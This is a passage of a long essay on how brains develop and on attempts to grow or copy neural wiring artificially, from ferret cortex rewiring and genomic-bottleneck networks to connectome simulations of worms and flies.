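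Barabási and colleagues extend this explanation to the defects that remain when both eyes are closed, which they attribute to hearing or movement signals taking over. This may be right, but it makes their view hard to refute, because some other input could nearly always explain the defects. Their own method avoids this problem by silencing all inputs at once.

Competition can also build structures that an animal doesn't normally have. In a frog, each half of the tectum ordinarily receives axons from only one eye. When experimenters transplanted a third eye onto a tadpole's head, its axons grew into one half of the tectum and formed alternating stripes with the axons from the normal eye, like the stripes in the visual cortex of cats and monkeys. The stripes depend on neural firing. Wild frogs don't have three eyes, so no frog gene can have evolved to lay out the stripes. They must result from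 rules that serve other purposes in a normal tadpole. This emergent process inside a brain supports the simple-rules argument, although the rules act on axons that chemical cues have already guided to the tectum.

Neural activity can also arise without experience. Before a young mammal can see, waves of firing spread across its retina. Cells close together fire at nearly the same time and distant cells don't, so the timing carries information about where each axon started. Synapses that strengthen when cells fire together can therefore sharpen the map that the chemical gradients began. The genome specifies the cells that generate the waves, so the developmental program produces a kind of training data.

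Neural activity might instruct the wiring, or it might only keep neurons healthy enough to wire themselves. Neuroscience News' *Study Shows How Brain Maps Develop to Help Us Perceive the World* describes an experiment by Hollis Cline's team that supports the first explanation. One group of tadpoles watched bars move from front to back, as the surroundings appear to when a tadpole swims forward, and developed a normal visual map. A second group watched bars move from back to front, and their axons grew to the wrong places. Both groups saw moving bars, so a lack of stimulation can't explain the difference.

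### Ferrets with visual input to auditory cortex

Mriganka Sur's laboratory asked whether visual input could make another part of the cortex work like visual cortex. In newborn ferrets, the researchers cut the fibres that carry signals from the ears to the auditory part of the thalamus, which relays them to the auditory cortex. Axons from the retina grew into the auditory thalamus, so the auditory cortex received signals from the eyes instead. Roe, Pallas and colleagues found an orderly two-dimensional map of the retina there, which they described in *A map of visual space induced in primary auditory cortex*. The same region normally contains a one-dimensional map of sound frequency.

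Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, examined whether neurons in rewired auditory cortex are organised like those in visual cortex. Neurons in visual cortex respond best to edges at a particular angle. Those with the same preferred angle lie together in patches, and in places the patches meet around a point like the blades of a pinwheel. The researchers imaged the auditory cortex of four rewired ferrets and the visual cortex of three normal ones while showing them striped patterns. Neurons in the rewired cortex were as selective for angle as those in normal visual cortex, and pinwheels had formed. But the rewired cortex had 1.1 pinwheel centres per square millimetre, compared with 4.5 in normal visual cortex, and its patches were larger and less regular. The auditory cortex of two normal ferrets didn't respond to the patterns.

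The connections within the cortex had also changed. A tracer injected at one point labelled connected cells in about 12 separate patches in both visual and rewired cortex, but in only about 4 in normal auditory cortex. In *Cross-modal reorganization of callosal connectivity without altering thalamocortical projections*, Pallas, Littman and Moore (1999) found changes in the fibres linking the two hemispheres but none in those from the thalamus to the cortex.

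The ferrets could also use this cortex. In *Visual behaviour mediated by retinal projections directed to the auditory pathway* (2000), von Melchner, Pallas and Sur rewired one hemisphere of each ferret's brain and left the other intact. According to Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006), they trained each ferret to go left when a light reached the intact hemisphere and right when it heard a sound, then presented a light to the rewired hemisphere. The ferrets went left. This shows only that they treated the light as more like the training light than like a sound, though Mind Hacks concludes that they experienced it as visual.

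People who think the cortex is a general learner often cite these ferrets, with some reason. No gene can have evolved to put pinwheels in auditory cortex, so the same tissue must be able to organise itself around different kinds of input. Sur told a reporter that other areas could in principle, though not yet in practice, take over from a damaged visual cortex (Bioprocess Online, 2000).

The rewired region of the ferrets' cortex already had its layers, its cell types and its fibres from the thalamus, so the experiment doesn't show that the cortex starts out like Turing's notebook. The auditory thalamus also has an ephrin gradient, which the arriving retinal axons use to line up in order. The retina was normal, so it had already turned light into the kinds of signal that visual cortex receives. The map was less orderly than a real visual cortex's, perhaps because the tissue kept some of its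 auditory organisation. A builder relying on general learning would still have to supply much of this structure or find a substitute for it.

### How a critical period opens and closes

A kitten's cortex is most sensitive to the closing of one eye between about four and eight weeks of age, and the effect disappears at around three months. Biologists call such a window a critical period. Most of what they know about its mechanism comes from mice and rats, where it works roughly as follows:

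1. Chemical cues and early activity connect both eyes to the visual cortex. Inhibitory neurons, which make other neurons less likely to fire, are still immature, and closing an eye has little effect.
2. Certain inhibitory neurons mature and release more GABA, the cortex's main inhibitory neurotransmitter. Once inhibition is strong enough, the period opens.
3. Inputs from the two eyes compete. If one eye is closed, its synapses weaken within days and the other eye's inputs then gain strength. Neurons dismantle some connections and grow others.
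4. A mesh of proteins and sugars hardens around many of the inhibitory neurons, and other molecules damp the signals that promote change. The period closes, and large rearrangements become rare.

Experimenters can interfere with several of these steps. Takao Hensch and colleagues reported in 1998 that closing one eye had almost no effect in mice without the gene for GAD65, an enzyme that makes GABA. Giving these mice diazepam, a drug that strengthens GABA's action, restored the usual shift towards the open eye. Later experiments used the same drug to open the period early in normal mice. Dissolving the mesh in adult rats restores some of the lost plasticity. Mice without the gene *Lynx1*, which normally damps one of the signals for change, remain plastic as adults.

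So the capacity to be rebuilt by experience depends on particular genes, which is the scaffolding argument's point about restructuring mechanisms in general. Experience also affects when the critical period closes, because raising an animal in darkness delays it. The genes don't determine the outcome either, since the same machinery will favour whichever eye is open. A builder who wanted a brain-like process to develop in this way would need the rules for when connections can change as well as the rules for how they change.

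### Assembly, updating and tuning

In the usual two-phase account of development, genes wire the brain roughly, and experience then prunes and refines it. Navlakha, Bar-Joseph and Barth (2018) observe in *Network Design and the Brain* that engineered networks usually begin with few connections and gain more, whereas a developing brain first makes too many. Barabási, Engert and Ferreira Castro think the two-phase account overstates the role of experience. Karpova (2025) explains in *A new model for neural circuit formation* that the account doesn't fit animals that can do complicated things just after birth.

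They propose three systems instead. In assembly, the developmental program forms working circuits without instruction from patterns of firing. Updating is a rapid change after a single important event, as when an animal falls ill after one meal and avoids that food from then on. Tuning is slow adjustment through repetition, as when a movement improves with practice.

The evidence for assembly is strongest in larval zebrafish, where one complete behaviour, from visual input to tail movement, worked after development without spikes. More than a century ago, experimenters also raised tadpoles in an anaesthetic and saw normal patterns of behaviour after it wore off. In mice, the evidence covers anatomy up to birth but not whether the circuits function. In cats and ferrets, growth produces much of the visual cortex's early organisation, but activity can then change it a great deal.

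Critical periods don't fit the scheme neatly. Closing one eye for weeks is a prolonged change rather than a single event, and it almost completely eliminates the cortex's response to that eye, which is far more than fine adjustment. Either tuning can sometimes undo what assembly has built, or assembly in mammals isn't finished when experience begins. The second possibility is especially plausible for humans, whose brains form a large share of their synapses after birth.

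Researchers can't silence a human brain during development, but cataracts provide a natural version of the closed-eye experiment. A child born with a dense cataract in one eye usually never sees well with that eye if surgeons remove the cataract late, even though the eye is then clear. Human vision therefore needs activity at the right time as well as the right structure. The developmental program can't have built a dedicated circuit for abilities that no ancestor had, such as reading. It can only provide circuits that can learn, and none of these experiments measured how much structure such circuits need.

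## Artificial networks grown from a compact code

The zebrafish raised under anaesthetic had a working circuit before they had any experience, so the information behind that circuit came mostly from the genome and the egg. Peter Robin Hiesinger, a neurobiologist at the Free University of Berlin, argues in *The Self-Assembling Brain* (2021) that only growth can turn such information into a brain. He calls this process algorithmic growth, in which each round of gene activity creates the conditions for the next. For example, an axon can't turn towards a group of cells that hasn't formed yet, and an axon that starts growing a day late will meet different tissue.

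If Hiesinger is right, nobody could read a brain's wiring off its DNA, even if they knew what every protein does. The only way to find the wiring would be to go through the steps of development, in an embryo or a simulation of one. TechTalks' *What AI researchers can learn from the self-assembling brain* reports that he contrasts this process with ordinary artificial networks, which engineers set up at full size with random weights and then train. He expects those networks to keep succeeding at particular tasks, but he knows of only the biological route to a specifically human intelligence, "with no shortcuts".

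### What Rule 110 proves

One of Hiesinger's examples is Rule 110, a relative of the Game of Life that needs only a single row of cells, each 0 or 1. The next row depends on the present one. To find a cell's new value, we look at the cell and its two neighbours and consult a table:

| Left neighbour, cell, right neighbour | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
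| New value of the cell | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The eight new values, read as a binary number, make 110, which gives the rule its name. Here are the first few rows from a single 1, with nothing but 0s on either side:

```
row 0    0 0 0 0 0 1
row 1    0 0 0 0 1 1
row 2    0 0 0 1 1 1
row 3    0 0 1 1 0 1
row 4    0 1 1 1 1 1
```

In row 1, the cell to the left of the original 1 has the neighbourhood 001, so it becomes 1. The original cell has 010 and stays 1. The cell to its right has 100 and stays 0, so the pattern spreads only to the left. The first gap appears in row 3, where the middle of the three 1s from row 2 has 111 and becomes 0.

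After a few hundred rows, the pattern shows irregular structures moving across a regular background and colliding. In work published in 2004, Matthew Cook proved that such structures can carry out any computation. Stephen Wolfram, who numbered these rules, had coined the term "computational irreducibility" for a process whose outcome nobody can find much faster than by running it.

Cook's proof means that no single method can answer every question about where patterns in Rule 110 end up. Conway's proof showed the same for Life. In 2006, Turlough Neary and Damien Woods showed that a general method for jumping far ahead in Rule 110, using a huge number of processors at once, would make similar speedups possible for every problem that ordinary computers can solve in a reasonable time. Most computer scientists think that is impossible, though nobody has proved it.

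But some questions can still be answered without working out the other rows. Starting from a single 1, the leftmost 1 in row 1,000 is 1,000 places to the left of where the pattern began. Some equally short rules are predictable throughout. In Rule 90, a cell becomes 1 when exactly one of its two neighbours is 1, and a formula gives every later row. Row 1,024, for example, contains only two 1s, each 1,024 places from the starting position. Both rules have tables with eight entries, so you can't tell from a code's length whether its result can be predicted without computing every step.

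Nobody has shown that a brain's development is irreducible in Wolfram's sense, and some of its results can clearly be predicted without simulating it. A biologist who knows the gradients of Eph receptors and ephrins can say roughly where an axon from the nasal side of the retina will stop. The exact position of each synapse may be predictable only by simulating development, but a builder may not need to predict it, because the genome doesn't fix it.

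Hiesinger also says that a gigabyte of genomic information "can produce much much more information through a growth process". This isn't right in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, because running the growth steps doesn't lengthen the shortest description of the result. Myers's point about interactions between cells was weak for the same reason. The physicist Charles Bennett has a separate measure, logical depth, which is roughly how long the shortest program takes to produce its result. A brain could have a short description and great depth. Hiesinger's practical point still holds, since he was answering people who say that the genome is too small to matter and that intelligence must therefore come entirely from learning.

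Having to run a process also doesn't mean having to understand it. A farmer with an incubator can hatch chicks without knowing any embryology, and an embryologist would need the same three weeks. Irreducibility therefore helps the simple-rules argument, because it removes much of the advantage of full understanding. But the farmer starts with an egg. Engineers who start without one have to find a code, and if growth has no shortcut, they must grow every candidate before testing it.

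### Zador's case for inherited wiring

Zador thinks most of what animals do comes from inherited wiring. He mentions an image-recognition system trained on more than ten million questions with their answers. A child who asked one question a second, day and night, would need almost four months to collect that many. Zador allows that children may learn from unlabelled experience by some better method that nobody has discovered. But he doubts that any learning method could explain the abilities of animals that have very little time to learn, or behaviour such as the burrowing of deer mice. Closely related species of these mice dig burrows of very different shapes, and a mouse raised by a foster mother of another species still digs its own species' kind.

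He explains this by imagining two species that are equally capable as adults. The young of the first are born with 98 percent of their adult ability, while those of the second are born with 50 percent and need a month to learn the rest. The first species outcompetes the second because more of its young survive that month and they breed sooner. Learning is useful when surroundings change within an animal's lifetime. A fruit-eating animal might inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local groves are.

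Many abilities are partly innate and partly learned. When young rats first explore outside the nest, certain cells in the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory and navigation, begin to fire when the rat is in particular places, forming a map of its surroundings. Rats have an innate tendency to form this map, but its content depends on where they have been.

Zador explains why evolution would favour inherited wiring, but his reasoning doesn't show that machines need it, since engineers can train a network as much as their resources allow before putting it to use. However, if inherited wiring is what lets an animal learn from few examples, engineers have a reason to look for something similar.

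### A small network that writes a larger one

Zador and his colleagues Sergey Shuvaev, Divyansha Lachi and Alexei Koulakov tried this with two artificial networks in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*. A large one, which I'll call the working network, performs a task such as recognising handwritten digits. A much smaller one, the genomic network, generates the working network's weights.

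In the digit experiment, every neuron in the working network had a label of ten binary digits, which the researchers compare to molecular tags on a real neuron. To set the weight of the connection from neuron 0000110101 to neuron 1100000011, for example, a computer feeds all twenty digits into the genomic network, which outputs the weight as a single number. Repeating this for every possible connection fills in the whole working network, as if each axon formed connections according to its own neuron's tag and the tags of other neurons.

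The search for a good genomic network goes round a loop:

1. Start with a working network that has random weights, and train it briefly on the task.
2. Train the genomic network to reproduce the resulting weights as closely as it can from the labels.
3. Discard the working network's weights and replace them with the ones the genomic network generates.
4. Train the working network briefly again, and repeat.

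The genomic network has too few weights to memorise the large one, so it can only capture regularities. Over many rounds (500 for the digits), the two networks converge on a solution that does the task and is easy to compress. The researchers then generate a new working network and test it without further training.

| Task | Compression | Correct before further training | Correct after ordinary training |
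|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Small colour photographs in ten categories | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

Guessing would score 10 percent on each task. For the digits, a genomic network with 1,973 adjustable numbers generated the weights for a working network with 636,010. When the researchers shuffled those weights, performance fell to chance, so it depended on the position of each weight as well as the general range of values.

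The method also worked on networks that choose actions. A network with 3.3 million weights that plays the video game *BeamRider* still played almost perfectly from the start after about 3,500-fold compression. A network controlling a simulated cheetah, which has to run forwards, did best with much milder compression, about fivefold. Ordinary training often taught the cheetah to tumble on its head or glide along on its back, which earned as much reward as running. With compressed networks it ran normally, apparently because a short code is too small to encode such odd solutions.

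The bottleneck only sometimes kept what was useful for related tasks, although Shuvaev and colleagues had hoped it would. When the genomic network had been trained on digits, the working network learned pictures of clothing slightly more slowly than one with random weights. Wiring from the photograph task cut training on reading house numbers from about twenty passes through the data to one, as did the full uncompressed weights. When the researchers transferred only the first layer, which detects simple features, the compressed version needed 3.2 passes to reach 50 percent accuracy and the uncompressed one needed 4.8. Transferring the last two layers slowed learning. The compressed cheetahs also adapted faster when gravity increased by half, though they ran badly at first.

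The genomic network mostly provided a head start. On the photographs, a network that began at 76 percent then improved at the same rate as any other network that had already reached 76 percent. Zador wanted more than this from inherited wiring, since young animals seem to learn faster as well as start better.

The phrase "before further training" needs qualifying, because although the generated network had no practice, its genomic network came from hundreds of rounds in which other versions did practise and their improved weights went back into the code. No known mechanism copies learned changes in an animal's synapses into its DNA. The researchers acknowledge that their method is Lamarckian, meaning that acquired traits pass to offspring, and biologically unrealistic. They used it because following a gradient is much faster than waiting for beneficial mutations. The result shows that compact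 codes for these tasks exist and that gradient descent can find them, but it gives little indication of how long evolution would take.

The compression ratios are impressive but in line with other work. Engineers can often delete 90 percent of a trained network's weights with little loss. Diamond's *DNA to AI*, a press release from the laboratory where Zador works, puts the compression implied by a human genome at 400,000-fold. A genomic network can grow much more slowly than the network it generates, because doubling the number of neurons adds only one binary digit to each label. Larger networks could therefore reach much higher ratios if their wiring is regular enough, but whether a brain's wiring is that regular remains an open question.

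I think the labels are the weakest part of the analogy. A programmer can number 800 neurons effortlessly, and the researchers don't count the labels as part of the genome. The input neurons' labels even include each pixel's position in the image. In an embryo, neurons get their labels only through the long sequence of cell divisions and signals that Hiesinger describes. The genomic network skips much of that work because it starts with the labels already assigned. It also computes any weight in one pass, without computing the others, which is the kind of shortcut he says a brain doesn't have.

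### A modular network

*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to a network made of repeated modules, which is closer to the brain Kurzweil had in mind. In one task, the network had to read a stream of 0s and 1s and report whether the number of 1s among the last few digits was odd or even. If the stream ends 1 0 1 1, the count of 1s is even for the last two digits, even for the last three and odd for the last four. The network had to answer for every length up to some maximum, so a higher maximum required more memory.

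The researchers first trained one module of 20 to 80 neurons to handle two digits. They then copied the module's internal wiring into a new module, which handled three digits, and so on. They compare this to how genes are duplicated in evolution and the copies take on new uses. Earlier work had shown that copying the connections between modules failed, so a small network generated them from the identities of the sending and receiving neurons and the module's place in the chain.

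With modules of 80 neurons and a maximum of 40 digits, these links contain about 243,000 weights. By my count, the small network that generates them uses about 3,000 adjustable numbers. That count includes the description of each neuron, which training had to find in this case, so it is a fairer measure of the code's length than the count for the digit experiment.

The researchers also trained the links directly, one weight at a time, for comparison. Both kinds of network solved the task, but with different wiring, as had happened when the two-weight network was trained from different starting points. In the generated networks, the links into one module resembled those into another, with average correlations of 0.67 to 0.90. In the directly trained networks, the correlations were only 0.05 to 0.14. The generated wiring also withstood random disturbance better when the modules were small.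 The compact code covered only part of the design, because ordinary training still had to supply the first module's internal wiring and all the output connections.

### Local rules that grow a picture

*Growing Neural Cellular Automata*, by Alexander Mordvintsev, Ettore Randazzo, Eyvind Niklasson and Michael Levin (2020), describes a system that, unlike the networks described so far, grows in Hiesinger's sense. Mordvintsev and colleagues chose a result, a small picture such as a cartoon lizard, and had a computer search for a local rule that would produce it, whereas Conway chose the rule for Life first and then discovered what it produced.

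Each cell in the grid holds sixteen numbers. Four set its colour and opacity, and the other twelve have no fixed meaning, so cells can use them as signals, somewhat as real cells use chemicals. Every cell has the same small neural network, which takes in the cell's own numbers and the differences among its neighbours' numbers and determines how the cell changes. At each step, a random half of the cells update, so the pattern can't rely on a shared clock.

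Growth starts from a single live cell. After 64 to 96 steps, the computer compares the grid with the target picture and uses gradient descent to adjust the shared network. No input specifies whether a cell belongs to the tail or the head, so training has to find a rule that determines this from the signals around the cell.

The first rules found this way grew a good lizard in the allotted time, but when the researchers let them run longer, some lizards dissolved and others kept growing without limit. Training had tested the picture only at the end of that time, so it had no effect on what happened afterwards. The researchers corrected this by often starting training from lizards that had already grown, which favoured rules that kept the pattern stable. When they also cut holes in some of these lizards during training, the resulting rules could regrow large missing parts. Some of the stable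 rules could repair limited damage even without this extra training.

Search succeeded here, and the builders didn't need to know anything about how the cells would coordinate. But they had to specify exactly what the lizard should look like and notice each way a rule could pass the test and still be unsatisfactory.

The rule isn't compact, though. It has around 8,000 weights, while the picture of the lizard contains only 6,400 numbers (40 by 40 pixels, with four numbers per pixel). Although the rule doesn't compress the picture, it can grow it from one cell and repair it.

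Other researchers have used similar methods to grow networks instead of pictures. In a neural developmental program, each artificial neuron runs the same small network, which uses local signals to determine whether the neuron divides and how strongly it connects. Neurons that follow the same rule tend to end up alike, so designers have added ways to keep them different, such as an internal state that each new neuron inherits from its parent. Real embryos also depend on such inheritance. The networks grown so far are small and control simple simulated tasks. According to the Evolving Self-Organisation Workshop, self-organising systems are hard to enlarge because their dynamics are complicated, and ordinary gradient-based training or simpler models do better in many fields. Hiesinger told TechTalks that nobody had yet demonstrated anything that an evolved, growing network could do and a conventionally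 trained one couldn't.

### Working backwards from a mouse brain

The lizard automaton suggests a way to study real development. If a computer can find a rule that grows a picture, it might also find one that grows a mouse's brain wiring, and biologists could compare that rule with the mouse's own. In a 2026 project called CONGA (Connectome-Generating, AI-Generating Algorithm), researchers trained a neural cellular automaton to reproduce mouse brain connections measured by axon tracing, in which experimenters inject a marker at one place in the brain and see where the axons carry it.

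The researchers then compared the artificial cells' internal numbers with gene expression (which genes are active and how strongly) at the same positions in the mouse brain. Nothing had required these numbers to resemble gene expression, so a strong match would be evidence that the automaton's program resembled the mouse's developmental program. The automaton did better than a simple linear model with no growth, but only when it was small. The researchers take this as a sign that compact programs are closer to the biology.

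The dependence on size is the most interesting part of the result. A large automaton can fit the data in many ways, most of them unrelated to what a mouse does, and limiting its size removes some of them. But the comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because almost everything in a brain varies smoothly from place to place. Neighbouring regions tend to have similar connections and gene activity, so two smooth patterns can correlate even when they are unrelated. A linear model is also easy to beat. And because each injection in axon tracing covers many axons, the data show which areas connect, so even a perfect fit would leave out the wiring between individual neurons.

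A stronger test would be to interfere with the program. If one of the automaton's internal signals matched an ephrin gradient, removing that signal should disturb the artificial wiring in the same way that removing the ephrin disturbs a real mouse's wiring. If the automaton passed many such tests, it would be hard to dismiss as just a fit to the data.

### The genome as a generative model

CONGA's designers looked for a correspondence between a program's internal variables and genes. Mitchell and Cheney give reasons to expect a messy correspondence. They reject the common description of the genome as a blueprint, because each part of a blueprint matches a part of the building and a blueprint lacks building instructions. They find "program" better because it suggests a series of steps, but they object that it also suggests separate instructions carried out in a fixed order, when no stretch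 of DNA contains the instruction for a particular step of development. A recipe is closer still, because its result depends largely on chemistry and physics, but it is too vague to turn into a mathematical model.

They propose instead that the genome is a generative model, like the compressed middle of an autoencoder that makes images. Many such autoencoders store a range of likely values for each variable, and drawing different values from those ranges gives a different but recognisable horse each time. In the same way, one genome can produce many slightly different brains. Evolution acts as the encoder, which does the compressing, and development acts as the decoder.

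On their account, DNA directly encodes how readily particular molecules stick to one another or to the DNA itself. Together, these affinities determine which genes are active in which cells, and so make some courses of development much more likely than others. Because each trait depends on many affinities, any of which can also influence many other traits, an engineer couldn't expect to find the genes for the visual cortex and copy only those.

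Mitchell and Cheney themselves point out a gap in the analogy. Gradient descent adjusts each of an autoencoder's weights according to its effect on the error, but evolution has no equivalent calculation. An animal lives or dies as a whole, so selection doesn't identify which of its affinities was responsible. They list this among their open questions, along with how much the genome leaves to the physics of cells. The generative-model view is therefore a promising way to organise what biologists know, but it doesn't yet give engineers a model they can run. Shuvaev and colleagues' genomic network is a working generative model of a sort, partly because gradient descent supplies the error signal that evolution lacks.

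Zador's laboratory has also studied genomes that specify probabilities instead of exact weights. In *Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability* (2024), the genome sets only the probability that one type of cell connects to another. The resulting individuals differ, which helps a population in an unpredictable environment because some of them are likely to suit the conditions that arise. This models development more realistically than a network that generates the same weights every time.

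### Many codes for one result

The largest network whose compression I have described has a few million weights, and the modular one has about 3,000 neurons. Both are far smaller than a mouse's brain. They are also not very brain-like. Engineers chose the layers or modules in advance, the units have no cell types beyond what their labels imply, and nothing in the code governs how the connections should change later in life. The growing lizard has something like a code for later change, because the same rule builds and repairs it, but it doesn't compute anything.

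Even if these methods improved enough to grow a network with the exact wiring of a mouse's visual cortex, the code would probably not be the mouse's, because different codes can give the same result. This also happens in nature. The worm *C. elegans* and its distant relative *Pristionchus pacificus* both form a vulva from much the same cells, but they use different chemical signals to start the process.

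Models of real connectomes show that finished wiring only loosely constrains the process that produced it. University of Chicago's *Surprisingly simple model explains how brain cells organize and connect* (2024) describes one self-organising model that applies across a wide range of organisms. Such a general model can't include what distinguishes one animal's development from another's. *Decoding Cortical Microcircuits* (2025) compresses the wiring of mouse visual cortex into a short code and generates similar circuits from it without simulating growth.

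Researchers can rule out more candidate codes by testing them against more than the finished network. The Paris Brain Institute describes a model by Vito Dichio and Fabrizio de Vico Fallani that follows the worm's wiring as it develops. Fewer wrong mechanisms can match the wiring at several ages than at one. Gene expression data, as used in CONGA, add another constraint, and experiments that remove a gene would add more.

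Any code that produces the right wiring will do for a builder who only wants to reproduce a newborn's brain as it is at one moment. But a brain goes on using many of the same genes to adjust its connections, so a code that reached the right wiring by another path could behave differently from then on. Mordvintsev and colleagues' automata are a small example. Two rules can grow lizards that look identical at step 96, but when someone lets them run longer or cuts off a tail, one recovers and the other falls apart.

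## Copying the wiring of a worm and a fly

Engineers who copy a finished nervous system don't need to find a code that grows one. Whether the copy works depends on how much of the animal's behaviour follows from its wiring. This has been tested longest on the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons.

John White and colleagues published a map of the connections between the worm's neurons in 1986, after tracing them through thousands of electron microscope images. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2011) describes a major gap in this map among the neurons of the ventral cord, which runs along the belly and controls the body muscles. Earlier attempts to complete the map had assumed, without good grounds, that a few traced neurons were typical of the others. Biologists sequenced the worm's genome in 1998, the first of any animal, and by then had also recorded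 every cell division between the egg and the adult. They knew more about this animal's parts than about any other's, but nobody has yet simulated a worm that does everything a real one does.

### Two simulated worms

OpenWorm, an open-source project begun in 2011, aims to simulate the whole worm. Its contributors built a soft body out of simulated particles, with muscles along its length. They also wrote separate software that generates models of the nervous system from the connectome. In the published demonstrations, a preset wave of muscle signals, rather than a simulation of the 302 neurons, makes the body swim in simulated liquid and crawl on simulated gel.

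In 2014 Timothy Busbice, one of the project's founders, loaded a simplified version of the connectome into a wheeled Lego robot, with a sonar sensor standing in for the worm's nose. The robot drove forward, then stopped and backed away when it came near a wall, although nobody had written a rule for avoiding walls. This suggests that the worm's wiring produced the behavior, but a robot with two motors can't do much, and many other networks would also make it reverse when its sensor fires. To show that the worm's wiring was responsible, one would have to scramble the connections and find that the robot stopped behaving sensibly.

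BAAIWorm, a model from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, covers less of the worm but in more detail (Zhao et al., *An integrative data-driven model simulating C. elegans brain, body and environment interactions*, 2024). It has 136 neurons, mostly involved in sensing and movement. Each has a realistic shape and simulated ion channels, the pores that let charged particles in and out of a cell. The neurons control a soft body in a three-dimensional liquid, and the body's position determines what the sensory neurons detect next. The simulated worm zigzags towards food much as real worms do.

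The connectome shows which neurons connect but not how strongly. Zhao and colleagues adjusted the strengths until the activity of the simulated neurons rose and fell together in roughly the patterns that other researchers had recorded in living worms. So BAAIWorm is based on recordings of the animal's activity as well as its wiring. It reproduces only a small part of what a worm does. Real worms also lay eggs, mate, and learn to avoid bacteria that have made them ill.

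### What the worm's map doesn't show

An electron microscope image shows where a synapse is and how big it is. It doesn't directly show the synapse's strength or its sign (whether it excites or inhibits the receiving neuron). Modellers can guess the sign from the genes each neuron uses, but the guess may be wrong. For example, the temperature-sensing neuron AFD has the machinery to inhibit its partner AIY with the neurotransmitter glutamate, but in a living worm it excites AIY because it also releases peptides (short chains of amino acids).

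Most of the worm's neurons also don't fire spikes, whereas ours usually do. Their voltage rises and falls smoothly, and the amount of neurotransmitter they release changes with it. A modeller therefore needs to know how much and how quickly a change in voltage alters the release at each synapse, but the wiring map doesn't include those measurements.

Some signals don't pass through synapses. A neuron can release peptides into the surrounding fluid, and they drift to any cell with a matching receptor. Some cells in Thompson's evolved circuit also affected others without a wire between them.

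### Stimulating one neuron at a time

Nobody knew how much these gaps mattered across a whole nervous system until Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) switched on neurons one at a time and recorded which others responded (*Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*).

The researchers bred worms whose neurons switch on under purple light and glow more brightly when active. They used coloured markers to identify each neuron by name. They held each worm still under a microscope, aimed a focused beam at one neuron for a fraction of a second, recorded the rest of the head for 30 seconds, and then moved on to another neuron. They repeated this for up to 40 minutes in each of 113 worms. The measurements cover 23,433 ordered pairs of neurons, 66 percent of all possible pairs in the head.

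In 1,310 pairs, or 6 percent, stimulating one neuron reliably changed the activity of the other. The count includes indirect effects, such as a signal passing through a third neuron. The true number is probably higher, because the statistical test was strict and many pairs responded too inconsistently to pass it.

The wiring predicted some of this. Neurons with a direct connection were more likely to influence each other than neurons several steps apart, and several well-studied pairs behaved as expected. But many directly connected pairs showed no influence detectable in the experiment, and some pairs with hardly any wiring between them influenced each other strongly.

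A direct comparison would not be a fair test of the map, because a signal can travel by many routes at once. Randi and colleagues therefore built a simulation from the connectome and stimulated its neurons in the same way. They used synapse counts as connection strengths and guessed from gene activity whether each connection excites or inhibits. The simulation scored below 0 on a scale where 1 means its responses match the real ones perfectly and 0 means they are no better than guessing the average response for every pair of neurons.

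They then let a computer choose the strengths and signs that best fitted the measurements, allowing only connections on the map. The match improved but was still poor, which suggests that unknown strengths and signs weren't the whole problem. Part of the remaining error may come from the simulation's simplified neurons, and part comes from signals that bypass the wiring.

To find those signals, the researchers repeated the experiment in 18 mutant worms that lack UNC-31, a protein that neurons need to release peptides. The mutants' responses fitted the wiring somewhat better than normal worms' did. In 53 pairs, one neuron influenced the other in normal worms but not in mutants, which suggests that these neurons communicate only by releasing chemicals into the surrounding fluid. Some of these effects appeared in less than a second, about as fast as ordinary synaptic signals in the same experiment.

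The clearest case is a neuron called RID, whose few outgoing synapses are all weak. Stimulating it produced strong responses in three types of neuron that the simulation predicted would not respond. Those responses were weak or missing in the mutants, and all three types have receptors for peptides that RID makes. The shortest wired routes from RID to these neurons depend on single synapses that appear in only one of four mapped worms.

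The experiment also has limits. The genetic changes slowed the worms to an average of 0.02 to 0.03 millimetres per second, compared with 0.15 in normal worms, so their neurons may not have signalled normally either. The responses also varied between trials. Some connections that looked silent might work only in certain conditions, such as when a worm is hungry or when several neurons are active together. If so, the map would look less misleading, but a builder would need to know which connections work in which conditions.

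The measured influences also predicted how neurons behave without stimulation better than the wiring did. Modellers have begun to check their models against them. For example, *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) simulates a core group of neurons that control forward and backward movement, stimulates them one by one, and compares the results with the measured responses.

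In some ways, a wiring map alone has worked better for the fruit fly than for the worm, even though the fly has several hundred times as many neurons. This may be because more of the fly's neurons fire spikes, and because its modellers began with circuits that run fairly directly from a sense organ to a muscle.

### A fly brain with one adjustable number

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated 127,400 neurons from FlyWire, a connectome of an adult fly's brain with about 50 million synapses. From the map they took the number of synapses between each pair of neurons and the neurotransmitter each neuron probably uses, which a computer program had inferred from the electron microscope images. The neurotransmitter determined whether a simulated neuron excited or inhibited the neurons it connected to.

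Almost everything else in the model is the same for every neuron. Each one rests at −52 millivolts and fires when it reaches −45. When a neuron fires, it raises the voltage of every neuron it contacts if it is excitatory and lowers it if it is inhibitory, in proportion to the number of synapses between them. This effect fades within milliseconds, and the voltage drifts back towards rest.

Suppose a spike reaches a resting neuron through 100 excitatory synapses. In the model, the neuron's voltage peaks about 9 milliseconds later at 4.3 millivolts above rest. The threshold for firing is 7 millivolts above rest, so the neuron doesn't fire. Two such spikes arriving together would raise the voltage by up to 8.7 millivolts, so the neuron fires when it reaches the threshold. Its voltage then drops back to −52 millivolts, and it stays silent for 2.2 milliseconds. A network of these units is called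 a leaky integrate-and-fire model, because each unit adds up its input while slowly losing it.

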